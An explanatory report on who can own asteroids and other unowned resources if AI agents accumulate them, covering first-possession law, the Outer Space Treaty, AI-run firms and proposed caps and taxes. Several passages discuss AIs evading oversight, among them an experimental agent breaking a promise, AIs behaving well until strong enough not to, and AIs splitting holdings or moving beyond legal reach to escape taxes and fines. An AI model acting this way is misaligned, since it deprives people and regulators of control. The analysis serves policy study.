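# Property and governance of unowned resources when AI agents accumulate them

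## What unowned resources are and what it means to capture them

An unowned resource is something useful that no person, firm or state holds under a recognised claim. Most of the energy and matter that anyone could ever use is unowned, because nearly all of it lies away from the Earth, in asteroids, moons, planets and the sunlight that misses them. Lawyers and economists have long studied how such things come to have owners. AI agents are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and can trade, hire, build or invest with little human direction. They change the question because they could work where people cannot live and could reinvest their earnings for as long as they kept running. The worry is capture, in which one actor or a small group gains lasting control of most of a resource that was open to all.

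Suppose AI agents run an entire mining firm, which sends a spacecraft to a metal-rich asteroid that nobody owns. The machines on board dig, refine and build, mostly making more machines like themselves. The firm sells a little metal to pay its bills and puts the rest into growth instead of distributing profit. If its equipment doubled every year, one tonne would become about a thousand tonnes in ten years and a million in twenty, and the firm would eventually look for a second asteroid. This growth takes nothing from any existing owner, but it leaves less for anyone who arrives later.

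No firm can do this today. AstroForge, a Californian start-up, hopes to mine asteroids eventually, but it lost its first spacecraft. In June 2026 Aerospace America described the second, the 200-kilogram DeepSpace-2, as mainly a test of the vehicle, though it will also try to photograph an asteroid and perhaps land on it or crash into it. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that the company's Autonomy-1 mission is to receive no commands from the ground after it separates from its launcher. Nobody has machinery that can copy itself out of asteroid rock. *Space governance*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares such machinery to an acorn, which turns soil and sunlight into an oak that drops many more acorns.

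### Resources without an owner

People use "unowned" for several legal situations. An asteroid is the usual example of something that nobody owns yet, although the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim one as territory and lawyers disagree about what a private miner may keep. The high seas are something that nobody may own, including states, but whoever catches fish there owns them.

Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, bases an economic analysis on whether possession extends to the whole stock of a resource or only to a one-time flow from it. A miner that owns only the ore it has lifted off an asteroid holds a flow, while one that owns the asteroid itself holds the stock. The distinction stops mattering when a firm turns the entire asteroid into machinery, because the flow eventually uses up the stock.

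Under open access, anyone may take from a resource and nobody may exclude others. Orbital slots, the positions satellites occupy, come close to this. Any country can file for one, and nobody can bar newcomers from those still free, although international radio rules protect a satellite already in place from interference. A managed commons, by contrast, belongs to a group that sets and enforces rules on its use. Schlager and Ostrom's *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* describes one at the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon in Turkey, which the government leases to a fishing co-operative. Members must live in one of three adjacent villages for at least six months and have no wage income. They patrol the boundary themselves, and in 1983 they caught three outside boats.

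Writers often confuse open access with a managed commons. Cole and Ostrom (2024) point out that the pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay, where herders add animals until the grass is gone, was open to all and so was nobody's property. Yet it is the standard example of a commons that fails. Schlager and Ostrom avoid this confusion by dividing property into five rights: to enter, to take products, to regulate use and make improvements, to decide who else may enter, and to sell or lease the rights to regulate and exclude. The Turkish fishers have all of these except the right to sell or lease. Under open access, everyone can enter and take products, and nobody can regulate use or exclude others.

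### First possession and the race it starts

Ownership of an unowned resource is usually decided by the rule of first possession, under which whoever first takes control of a thing becomes its owner. Oliar and Stern (2019) explain the rule's place in the law by tracing ownership backwards. A person normally owns a thing because an earlier owner transferred it, and the chain of transfers must start with somebody who got it from no one. The idea is at least as old as Roman law. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, cites the jurist Gaius for the principle that a thing belonging to nobody goes, by natural reason, to its first taker. Epstein (2020) notes that these early sources contain no practical reason for the rule.

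The Open Casebook chapter *Allocation* warns that it is also not obvious what counts as possession. Oliar and Stern see a trade-off in when the law awards rights. If it awards them too early, they may go to someone who never finishes the job, leaving the resource underused. If it awards them too late, too many competitors spend effort on a resource that only one can have. For example, letting a firm own an asteroid by touching it with a probe would encourage firms to send many cheap probes but do very little mining. If the law required a working mine instead, several firms would end up paying for mines on the same asteroid.

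The rule also rewards speed for its own sake. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* shows this with a model adapted from the economist Yoram Barzel. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West, they would earn an amount that rises by 10 each year and reaches 200 in some future year, *t*. The best plan is to stay in the East until *t*, but a farmer who waits that long will find the plot taken. A rival will give up 10 of income to move one year early and own the growing surplus for good, and another will move two years early to beat that rival.

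At a discount rate of ten per cent, moving *n* years early is worth 1,100 − 110*n* at the date of the move, which is zero when *n* is 10. Competition therefore leads someone to occupy the plot ten years too soon, and the losses of those ten years cancel the entire gain from farming it.

The loss is this complete only if the farmers are alike. A farmer who can move at lower cost than the rest needs to arrive only just before the next-best rival would, and keeps the difference between their costs. Lueck also sets out models in which claimants avoid the waste. An AI-run firm that built faster and more cheaply than its competitors would be in the same position as the lower-cost farmer. Racing would then waste less, but one claimant would collect more of the prize and start the next race with more machines, which is worse from the standpoint of capture than a wasteful race among equals.

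Haddock thinks first possession is especially wasteful for resources that people can already identify but cannot yet use profitably, such as the Moon's surface, because an authority could assign or sell title to them before any race began. Once a title is well defined, though, he sees strong efficiency grounds for enforcing it, however the holder got it, so even a critic of first possession would usually let an early taker keep the resource.

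### Control, claim and exclusion

Capturing a resource involves gaining physical control of it, obtaining a recognised claim to it, and becoming able to keep others out. These steps can happen in any order, and each can happen without the others.

The peoples of the North American interior physically controlled it long before the United States existed. The new country's law did not recognise them as owners and they could not hold off its settlers by force, so the interior counted legally as unowned, as Haddock observes. A claim can exist on paper alone. A government could register title to an asteroid that no craft has visited, and McKean lists awarding exclusive rights over resources that nobody can hold exclusively among the common errors of property policy. A power able to shoot down every craft that approached an asteroid could exclude rivals without landing there or asserting title.

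Real cases usually involve two of the steps but not the third. Maine's coastal lobster grounds have always legally belonged to the state, and anyone with a licence may fish them. But Schlager and Ostrom report that before 1920 the men of each harbour kept the nearby grounds to themselves by cutting intruders' traps. They had control and exclusion without a legal claim. Then motors let boats travel further. In the south, where deep bays had confined many crews to short summer seasons, outsiders moved in, and the open-water crews decided that a permanent trap-cutting war would hurt them more than sharing. In the north, many harbours kept their grounds, and the lobstermen of Monhegan Island persuaded the state legislature to close their waters for about half the year, so their power to exclude led to a legal claim.

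Lobstermen in areas defended against outsiders caught 60 per cent more lobsters per trap than those elsewhere, and in a sample of 27 they earned an average of $22,929 a year, compared with $16,449 elsewhere. The sample is small, and the grounds that crews chose to defend may have been richer to begin with. The southern harbours are more instructive for asteroids, because one change in transport there undid an arrangement that had looked settled.

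Haddock calls first possession "a civilized form of mightiest possession", since a first taker's title is worth nothing unless someone will enforce it. A firm on an asteroid would have no police within reach, so its claim would rest on governments that could seize a rival's assets on Earth, or on its own machines' ability to enforce it. Physical control and exclusion concern who can take a resource, and a recognised claim concerns who is allowed to keep it. None of these three steps determines who ought to have it.

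### How much is unclaimed

The International Astronomical Union (2015) puts the Sun's nominal output at 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts and the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance at 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth blocks sunlight over a disc with a radius of about 6,378 kilometres and an area of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it intercepts 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant* gives nearly the same figures. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that the world's energy supply for human use was just over 600 exajoules (600 × 10¹⁸ joules) in 2025, an average of about 19 trillion watts.

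| | Watts | Multiple of human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion |

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from the research group Forethought, uses the gap between the last two rows to suggest that harnessing the whole Sun could raise economic output a billionfold if raw materials were not a bottleneck. That is a big assumption, because somebody would have to find the metal for the collectors and build them. The essay is about a country that leads in AI, with an appendix on a single company. An AI-run firm would face the same physical constraints but would lack a state's territory, army and diplomats.

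Much of the energy that reaches the Earth is also unused. In a podcast interview about an economy in which AI does most of the work, Wiblin and Shulman discuss harvesting 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. That would supply about a million watts per person, compared with a few thousand now. Energy use could therefore grow several hundredfold before anyone needed energy from space. Shulman says that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, so some of this growth would raise its own questions about ownership.

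### Who the holder is

An AI-run firm is only one way AI could come to hold an asteroid. In the simplest arrangement, an AI agent serves an owner. *Delegation Rights* (2026) deals with a modest version of this, software that operates a person's account on a digital platform, and treats it as a way for account holders to exercise rights they already have. By the same reasoning, a mining machine is a tool, and the person, company or state that owns it captures the resource. If what the machine takes belongs to anyone, it belongs to that owner.

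When AI systems run a firm, they make its decisions, but the firm is the legal holder of its resources. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls such firms A-corps and gives a reason to expect them to accumulate resources. An agent running a vending machine needs stock, may do better with more stock or better inventory software, and cannot run at all without money for computing power. Agents with very different goals would share this interest in resources. Because the argument is based on what would be useful to a goal-directed system, it only gives a reason to expect an agent to acquire enough to serve its goal, which may be far less than everything. A firm would reinvest every cent, as the asteroid firm does, only if its goal had no natural stopping point or its shareholders never asked for a dividend.

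An AI can also be an unowned resource itself. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that collects its own payments and carries out its own contracts. If the record of who owned it disappeared, it would keep running as before. AI agents might start other agents that no person asked for. If nobody can trace an owner and the software runs on a large provider's servers, Fagan would generally apply first possession to the AI itself, giving it to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody. An ownerless mining machine could have complete physical control of an asteroid while no court recognised any claim to the asteroid or the machine.

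### Share of resources and absolute wealth

Capture by any of these holders would shrink everyone else's share of all resources, but it need not make them poorer. Suppose people own everything in an economy that produces 100 units a year. AI-run firms then open up space, output grows to 100,000 units, and people's share falls to 1 per cent. People now have 1,000 units a year, ten times what they had before, but almost no say in how the rest is used.

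An actor may have to choose between growing richer and holding a larger share of the total. Forethought gives the example of a country that leads in AI. The country can raise its output by selling its new technology abroad, but other countries then learn to copy what they buy. If it blocks the sales, it gives up some output but ends up with a larger share of world output.

Shulman is not worried about mass poverty. Governments already redistribute a noticeable part of output, around half in some places. If total wealth rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and they kept redistributing the same share, people would on average be hundreds of times richer, before counting anything from space. Shulman says this depends on citizens keeping some political influence, or on the people in charge remaining willing to spend a modest portion of the wealth on them. Tax offices may be unable to reach a firm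 that earns and reinvests everything on an asteroid, and a government with a tiny fraction of the available energy and machinery may be unable to make it pay. If their share of resources became small enough, a government and its citizens could therefore become poorer in absolute terms too, even while the economy as a whole was growing fast.

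## How AI agents come to hold assets, and the limits proposed on their holdings

An AI agent has no legal standing, so it cannot own a bank balance, a machine or an asteroid, but it can decide what happens to them while someone else holds the title. In some arrangements the owner checks every purchase, and in others the owner is little more than a legal formality.

### Control without title

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses a person's account. The person gives it a password or a payment card, with an instruction that may be very loose. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent has a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The bank still deals with the account holder, who owns whatever the agent earns and can change the password to cut off its access.

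A company could let an AI agent control assets without any human owner. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, but a limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. Fagan, drawing on the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, explains how a founder could use that flexibility to remove people altogether. The founder sets up an LLC, signs an operating agreement that obliges it to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then withdraws as its only member. The firm then has property and contracts but no people. Under the American uniform act on LLCs, a firm dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. However, the act does not list this among the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, so the founder may be able to override it in advance. New York allows 180 days, or whatever other period the agreement names. Fagan considers it uncertain whether such a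 firm could lawfully outlive the grace period. *How to Count AIs* points out that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves through a consensus algorithm.

In a trust, a trustee holds title to the assets, and the terms could require the trustee to follow the software's decisions. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) objects that companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries, and prefers a cryptographic wallet, which needs neither. Any person or program can create a wallet by generating a pair of linked keys. The public key identifies the wallet, and the private key is used to sign instructions to send money from it. The payment network checks that the signature matches, but not whether a human made it. If the private key exists only inside the agent's own system, nobody else can move the money, not even the developer or a court that has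 awarded it to a creditor. Two agents can also trade without being able to sue each other, because a program on the network can hold the payment until the job is done. Xu imagines agents that earn cryptocurrency and spend it on their own computing power and electricity, so that they keep running without a human paying for them.

This design is for future agents. Xu describes today's agents as dependent on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. A wallet also can't hold physical property such as a rocket. An agent that wanted one would have to pay a launch company, which would probably insist on a customer it could sue. A wallet gives an agent control and the power to exclude others, but not a recognised claim. The Maine lobster crews had much the same control over their harbours before 1920, also without a recognised claim.

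### Truth Terminal's money

At least one AI has become rich in this loose sense. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a performance artist from Wellington, New Zealand, created in 2024 and released on social media. According to Arkham, which tracks cryptocurrency holdings, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, October 2025) reported that the bot had made millions in cryptocurrency over the previous year.

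Truth Terminal acquired its assets without making any trades. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* describes the bot as able to produce only text and memes, and quotes Ayrey's announcement that he managed its wallet himself. He promised to transfer the wallet to a trust or something similar, and to leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent process for governing them. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey also sold the bot's holdings of a token called Fartcoin, privately and on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly".

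Ayrey therefore had the keys and the power to sell. Since the bot could not legally accept a gift, he most plausibly had legal title too, perhaps with some duty to spend the money as the donors expected. In 2025 he was building a non-profit foundation around the bot, but if the money moves there, the foundation will own it. The episode is good evidence that people will send money to an AI they find entertaining, but it does little to show that an AI can build up a fortune alone.

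### Accumulation without an instruction

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) comes closer to testing what agents do with resources when nobody gives them an economic strategy. Zhang and Shang built small artificial worlds, each with six identical agents running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy", lost 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to the model, and dropped out for good at zero. New energy came only from solving cybersecurity puzzles from a Google competition. Three puzzles appeared each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checked the answers. Agents could also send messages, give each other energy, vote and stand for office. The standard prompt told them to survive but not how.

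In a preliminary world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and elected leaders, who chose the largest available pack of shared resources seven times out of eight. But no agent gave another any energy.

The main experiment gave agents puzzles as work and ran in twelve worlds for up to 25 days. In six worlds, the agents elected an allocator who decided which agents got the day's puzzles. In the other six, they held the same elections, but the system assigned the puzzles at random regardless of who won. Agents made 86 transfers totalling about 135 units, though two worlds had none. Of these transfers, 34 went to agents that had too little to pay their next daily charge, and 32 of those gave the recipient enough to pay it. Agents also made loans and traded votes for work. One candidate promised a supporter a puzzle, but after winning it gave all three puzzles to other agents and later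 admitted breaking its promise.

Giving allocators real power over the puzzles made the agents less equal. Zhang and Shang averaged two measures of inequality, one for access to work and one for energy held, on a scale where zero is perfect equality. The worlds with allocators scored 0.085 higher (p = 0.025, right at the threshold set beforehand), and most of the difference was in energy. Allocators gave themselves more of the work, but they also left puzzles unassigned on fewer days, and agents' longest spells without work were shorter.

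Twelve more worlds tested three changes separately, with four worlds for each. When the instruction to survive was deleted, agents still rescued each other at about the same rate, and all of them still ran out of energy. Agents also continued to compete for office when neutral symbols replaced political words. Making energy worthless, so that an agent with none could carry on as before, had the largest effect. Transfers fell from 41 to 1, but the agents kept competing for puzzles. They held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises of access to work, and allocators more often favoured agents that had already had the most.

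This is the closest the experiments come to showing accumulation for its own sake, because the agents were competing for a reward that gave them no benefit. But there are more ordinary explanations. Developers train language models to solve the problem they are given, and the prompt presumably still included the instruction to survive, since Zhang and Shang changed only one feature at a time.

The agents also earned too little in these worlds to accumulate much. In the main experiment they solved 62 of a possible 900 puzzles and earned 944 units, while daily charges and model calls used roughly 3,800. They ran mainly on their starting energy and lasted 11 days on average. A rich agent could not buy equipment or create a second agent, so wealth could not compound the way it would on an asteroid. The experiments do support the narrower claim that whoever controls access to scarce work can make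 identical agents unequal within a few weeks.

AI agents might accumulate assets without aiming to. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and nobody can reliably tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over until machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on buyers never learning to identify mutants. But a mining firm that reinvests everything would look much the same from outside, whatever its software was trying to do.

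### AI that nobody owns

Somebody has to set up an account, company or wallet. Fagan considers what should happen when that person is hard to identify, or when an AI sets up another AI that no human asked for. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an AI that another AI set up in this way. Fagan disagrees. Where the link to a creator survives, he applies accession, the doctrine that gives a new thing to the owner of something prominently connected to it. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of a deposit owns the interest on it.

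Fagan tests the doctrine on an imaginary company, Parent, which tells a program called Orphan AI to find gaps between existing patents and make a profit. Without telling Parent, Orphan AI sets up a firm and sells medical software based on what it has found. Current law would probably prevent this, because firms need people in charge. If the law changed, Fagan would still give the profits to Parent. Orphan AI did most of the work, but it would not exist if Parent had not built it, and companies would invest less in such programs if they expected to lose the earnings.

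The case for accession weakens as programs become harder to trace. If an untraceable program is on a private server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to that firm, much as the law may give a wild animal to the owner of the enclosed land where someone catches it. He would apply first possession to untraceable programs on a large provider's cloud, because the provider did nothing to attract them and has no more reason than anyone else to look after them.

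Some owners will want to hide their connection to their AI agents. Fagan imagines an automated tax-filing service with no visible owner, which pays no tax on its income and can therefore undercut H&R Block. Taxed competitors gradually disappear, while the creator secretly collects the profits. Fagan argues that making the AI a legal person that paid its own taxes would not solve this, because it could avoid tax through ownerless programs of its own. He would rather give the program a traceable owner. If breaking its encryption costs more than it is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty. He sees no advantage in declaring such programs state property, since the state would still have to capture them and would have no competitors pushing it to act quickly.

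Fagan does not set out a separate rule for money an ownerless AI has gathered, but his argument suggests one. If accession gives a program's earnings to its owner, whoever captures the program should get its wallet as well. Often they would get it anyway, because the private key would be somewhere in the system they had broken into. The chance to take $50 million from an ownerless firm would attract plenty of hunters without a subsidy, although a firm that rich could also spend more on hiding. The law would have to change to allow this, since breaking into someone else's computer system is generally a crime.

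This has two problems. First, Fagan wants the new owner to take on the program's taxes and liabilities, which would deter hunters when its debts exceed its assets, and the victims of those programs would get nothing. Second, the fastest hunter will often be the creator, who may have kept a copy of the key. A creator could let the program run untaxed for ten years, then claim to have discovered it and gain a fortune with good title. A ban on creators claiming their own programs would help only if somebody could prove who the creator was, and the creator designed the program to prevent that.

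Machines in space would be harder to recover than money. If the same keys command a program on Earth and its equipment on an asteroid, a hunter who captures the program may also gain control of the equipment. But if the equipment runs its own copy of the software and ignores outside signals, the hunter gets at most a claim to it.

### A-corps

The alternative is to require an owner from the start. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to assign legal responsibility for an agent's actions. Each agent could be registered to a person who is accountable for everything it does, but the law seldom holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. The agent could instead become a legal person that can be sued, which would work only if it had assets for a court to seize.

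*How to Count AIs* proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a firm run by AI. It could hold property, make contracts and sue or be sued like any other company, but identifiable humans would have to own it. A public register would list each firm's identification number, its owners and the public keys of the AIs entitled to act for it. It could also list what each key may do. For example, one AI might be allowed to spend up to $10,000 in a single market until a certain date, and another to spend nothing. Anyone dealing with the firm could check a signature against the register almost instantly. A change of owner would take effect only once the register showed it.

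The law would treat anything signed with the firm's key as the firm's own act, whichever AI signed it and even if that AI had gone badly wrong. The firm would pay for any harm out of its own assets. Its owners would have limited liability, so they would normally lose no more than their stake. Courts could reach the owners' personal wealth if the owners had given the firm too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to conceal fraud. Owners who ordered the wrongdoing would be liable directly. The article leaves open the option of removing limited liability if it proves too lenient.

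Owners cannot watch everything, so the proposal also relies on the AI's dependence on the firm, whose property pays for the computing power that keeps the AI running. If the firm causes harm and a court takes some of that property, the AIs in charge have less to spend on their goals, whatever those goals are. A competent AI manager would therefore take precautions. It would also guard its keys, because another AI with different goals could use them to take the firm's property. Managers who misjudged this would lose everything, and the surviving firms would mostly be those whose AIs worked towards the same goals. The argument applies to any AI that acts as if it were pursuing a goal, even if it is not conscious and does not fear punishment.

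Fines are an awkward safeguard against capture, because they influence an AI by giving it reason to protect its holdings, and the same reason leads it to enlarge them. Fines also require assets that a court can reach. An AI that had moved most of its machinery to an asteroid would lose little if a court emptied its account on Earth, and an AI that expected to move soon might stop caring about fines before it left. *How to Count AIs* discusses the related fear that an AI will behave well only until it is strong enough not to. Part of its answer is that other A-corps would have a stake in lawful trade and would help to stop the offender, and that an AI with a legal way to grow rich has less reason to rebel. This is plausible while many firms are of similar size, but much less so once one firm holds most of the machinery.

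Until then, the human owner may be the stronger check. An owner can take all the assets as dividends and wind up the firm, but the article predicts that owners of successful firms will let each AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

Registration would eventually have to be compulsory, because money launderers do not want to know who their customers are, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. *How to Count AIs* would therefore require AI agents to register before taking significant economic actions, and require businesses to check their credentials. An unregistered agent would then have trouble buying computing power, even if it had plenty of money.

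### Bans, human beneficiaries and the AI that splits itself

In *The Rights Monster*, a working paper from November, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reported in September that state representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that an AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability. Delaware may take the opposite approach. Hoel and Aguirre report that it is exploring an entity similar to a single-member LLC that an AI agent would run entirely, which they think would amount to giving the agent a corporation's rights.

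A ban on AI personhood prevents an AI from holding title to assets, but none of the existing arrangements requires it to. Ayrey could still manage Truth Terminal's wallet in a state with such a ban. Splitting assets among many firms doesn't change this, because a ban that allows one firm with human owners also allows a thousand.

Hoel and Aguirre also want a natural person in control of every AI system. Other rules would require a human owner, as the A-corp does, or a human beneficiary, as trusts commonly have. A controller can stop the AI and an owner can take the money out, but a beneficiary may be entitled only to what the trust's terms provide. A trust that paid somebody one dollar a year and reinvested the rest would have a human beneficiary and could still grow indefinitely. Requiring a human owner doesn't limit holdings either, because one person can own a thousand firms. It does make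 those firms traceable to that person, unless the AI pays a thousand different people to be their owners in name.

Caps and taxes apply directly to holdings. *How to Count AIs* suggests taxing the assets of A-corps and redistributing the proceeds, and licensing rules that let a firm grow only as it builds a record of trustworthiness. How well such rules work when an AI splits its assets among several firms depends on their design. Suppose an AI controls $1 billion, which it can keep in one firm or divide equally among 100. The rates and limits in this example are invented.

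| Rule | One firm | 100 firms of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $10 million per firm | $990 million over the cap | Nothing over the cap |
| Yearly tax of 2% on a firm's assets above $10 million | $19.8 million | Nothing |
| Yearly tax of 2% on all assets | $20 million | $20 million |
| Most that one firm's accident can cost | $1 billion | $10 million |

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has studied the problem in the last row, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca considers human owners, who could divide their business among many thinly funded AI entities because each costs almost nothing to create. A minimum capital requirement for each entity would then be ineffective. Many of the entities would also run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once, and pooling their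 risks would not help. Zucca proposes adding up liability across all entities under common control and making developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models. An AI that split its own firm would benefit in the same way as a human owner, and the same remedy would apply.

*How to Count AIs* treats splitting into many A-corps as less of a problem. It argues in a footnote that each new A-corp would cost money to register and fund, and that a firm in many pieces is awkward to run, which is why AT&T does not have millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T has no cap to escape by creating subsidiaries. A cap would give AIs a reason to split, and an AI could keep a hundred sets of books much more easily than AT&T could. Hadfield and Koh add a reason to expect pressure on any limit, since AI agents may not suffer from the poor communication and dislike of work that help keep human firms from growing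 without bound.

Caps therefore depend on treating firms under common control as one. A register can show that firms share an owner, but common control is hard to establish when the owners differ and AIs make the decisions. Two firms that run on the same model may be rivals, because an AI whose goal is its own success gains nothing when its copy succeeds. They may also co-operate without exchanging a message, because each can work out what the other wants. Treating every firm that uses a popular model as a single holder would lump together thousands of unrelated businesses, while treating them all as separate would let a co-ordinated group exceed the cap. Payments between firms or shared keys would be better evidence of common control than a shared model, although an AI can generate new keys for every firm.

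A flat tax avoids the counting problem, because it takes the same amount however the AI arranges its holdings. A low rate would barely slow a fast-growing firm, though. If an asteroid firm's equipment doubled every year, a yearly tax of 2 per cent of its assets would add only about seven months to the time it took to grow a millionfold. Stopping the growth would take a yearly tax of 50 per cent. A small tax could still change who owns the equipment. If a government took its 2 per cent in machines and let them multiply at the same rate, it would own about a third of the total after 20 years. But taxing everything an AI held within a government's reach would give the AI one more reason to build beyond that reach, such as on an asteroid.

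## What existing law lets a first taker keep

An asteroid lies outside every country's territory, but a firm that mines one still answers to a government. The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967. It binds states, so it applies to companies, and any AI agents that run them, only through the states responsible for them.

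### The Outer Space Treaty

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty leaves space free for all states to explore and use, guarantees free access to every area of a celestial body, and requires states to use space for the benefit of all countries. Under Article II, the rule of non-appropriation, no state can acquire outer space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation" or in any other way. A state that plants a flag on the Moon or operates a base there for fifty years therefore gains no territory.

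Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is responsible for what its companies do in space as well as for what its own agencies do, and it must authorise and continually supervise those companies. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a launched object keeps jurisdiction over it. Being in space does not change who owns an object, including one "landed or constructed on a celestial body". A mining company therefore still owns its drill on an asteroid, whether or not it has any right to the rock underneath.

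Any state may withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, so a country whose firms were about to take most of the asteroid belt could leave it.

### Who owns the ore

None of these articles mentions ore. The United States and Russia both accept that a miner may dig it up, but they disagree about what rights the miner then has to it.

The American position, quoted in The Space Review's *Space mining*, is that Article I of the Outer Space Treaty includes a right to exploit resources. A miner using that right keeps its equipment, along with any protection from interference that comes with owning it, but gets no title to the ground beneath. A company can, however, remove and sell the ore without anyone claiming territory. Su also argues, in *Legality of Unilateral Exploitation of Space Resources under International Law*, that non-appropriation does not stop a state from exploiting resources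 on its own initiative. The Secure World Foundation, a space-policy organisation, favours rules under which people can possess and transfer resources without claims of sovereignty, as they already can with fish caught on the high seas.

Russia takes the opposite view in its *Submission on the Mandate and Purpose of the Working Group*, a paper for the UN talks on space resources. It treats resources as an integral part of outer space, even after a miner has dug them up. On this view, extraction cannot turn a rock into property because it does not change where the rock came from. A miner may use what it extracts, but nobody can own it. Iran (2026) likewise told the UN in April that the ban covers states, private entities and individuals. China has been less definite. It holds that resource use must conform to non-appropriation, and has asked the UN group to work out what that means in practice.

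The main question is whether the ban on appropriating a celestial body still applies to material removed from it. Russia's reading, that it does, is awkward for small amounts. Astronauts who melt lunar ice and drink it have appropriated it about as completely as anyone can, yet Russia accepts that the treaty allows use. The American reading is that the ban no longer applies, which becomes awkward when a firm could carry off a whole asteroid one tonne at a time without ever claiming territory.

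Some European governments base their position on Article I's requirement that space benefit all countries. According to the Space Review, Norway and Austria want the talks to learn from the rules for the deep seabed, and Belgium wants guarantees that states will share the profits fairly. These governments are more concerned with whether a miner can keep all the proceeds than with whether it can own the ore.

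### Four national laws and the Artemis Accords

The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws on space resources without waiting for international agreement. The American act of 2015 lets a citizen who recovers a space resource possess, own, transport, use and sell it, subject to the country's international obligations. "Citizen" includes any company organised under American law, regardless of who makes its decisions. An A-corp or even the memberless LLC that Fagan describes could therefore qualify, for as long as it lawfully existed.

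Under Luxembourg's 2017 law, space resources can be owned, but a company needs authorisation for each mission, and ministers must be satisfied with its managers' reputation and experience. A firm with no human managers would have no one for them to assess. The Emirates' 2019 law leaves the conditions for acquiring and trading resources to permits. Japan's 2021 law comes closest to plain first possession. A company with an approved plan owns what it mines once it takes possession intending to own it. If software ran the mine, a court might have to look for that intention in the plan the company had submitted.

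These laws settle ownership only in the courts of the country that passed them. An American miner could sue an American thief, but Russia objects that no state's law extends to territory outside its jurisdiction, and a Russian court would have no obvious reason to recognise the miner's title. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to sell platinum around the world, but it matters much less to an AI-run firm that turns nearly all its ore into more machines, because it has few buyers who need to be sure of their title.

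The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, are non-binding principles for space exploration. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The American delegation reported 61 signatories in April 2026, at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. China and Russia have not signed. The accords cannot change the Outer Space Treaty, but widespread practice among the treaty's parties can influence how lawyers interpret it, so each new signature slightly strengthens the American case that extraction is not appropriation.

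### The Moon Agreement and the UN talks

The 1979 Moon Agreement goes further than the Outer Space Treaty. It makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and forbids anyone to own resources still in the ground. States may take samples and use local materials to support their missions. They also agree to set up an international regime for mining when it "is about to become feasible". Few states have joined. China, the United States and Russia have all stayed out, so firms based there can ignore the agreement. Exovera's *China International Space Law* (2025) attributes the three states' absence to scepticism about international control of lunar and asteroid resources.

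The current talks began in 2021, when nine European states proposed a UN working group on space resources. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, separates provisions on which members broadly had a common understanding from the rest. The first category repeats much of the Outer Space Treaty. The second includes the sentence that matters most to a miner, which would confirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that members had still not agreed on that sentence in October 2025.

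In April 2026 Freeland told the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* that the group's members would receive a consolidated draft by early September and hold the first of up to six further meetings on 24 September, aiming for consensus by 2027. The question of ownership is therefore still open in late 2026. Even consensus might not settle it, because the principles would only be recommendations. Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), in *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, expect the draft to attract wide support as a compromise without resolving the basic disagreements.

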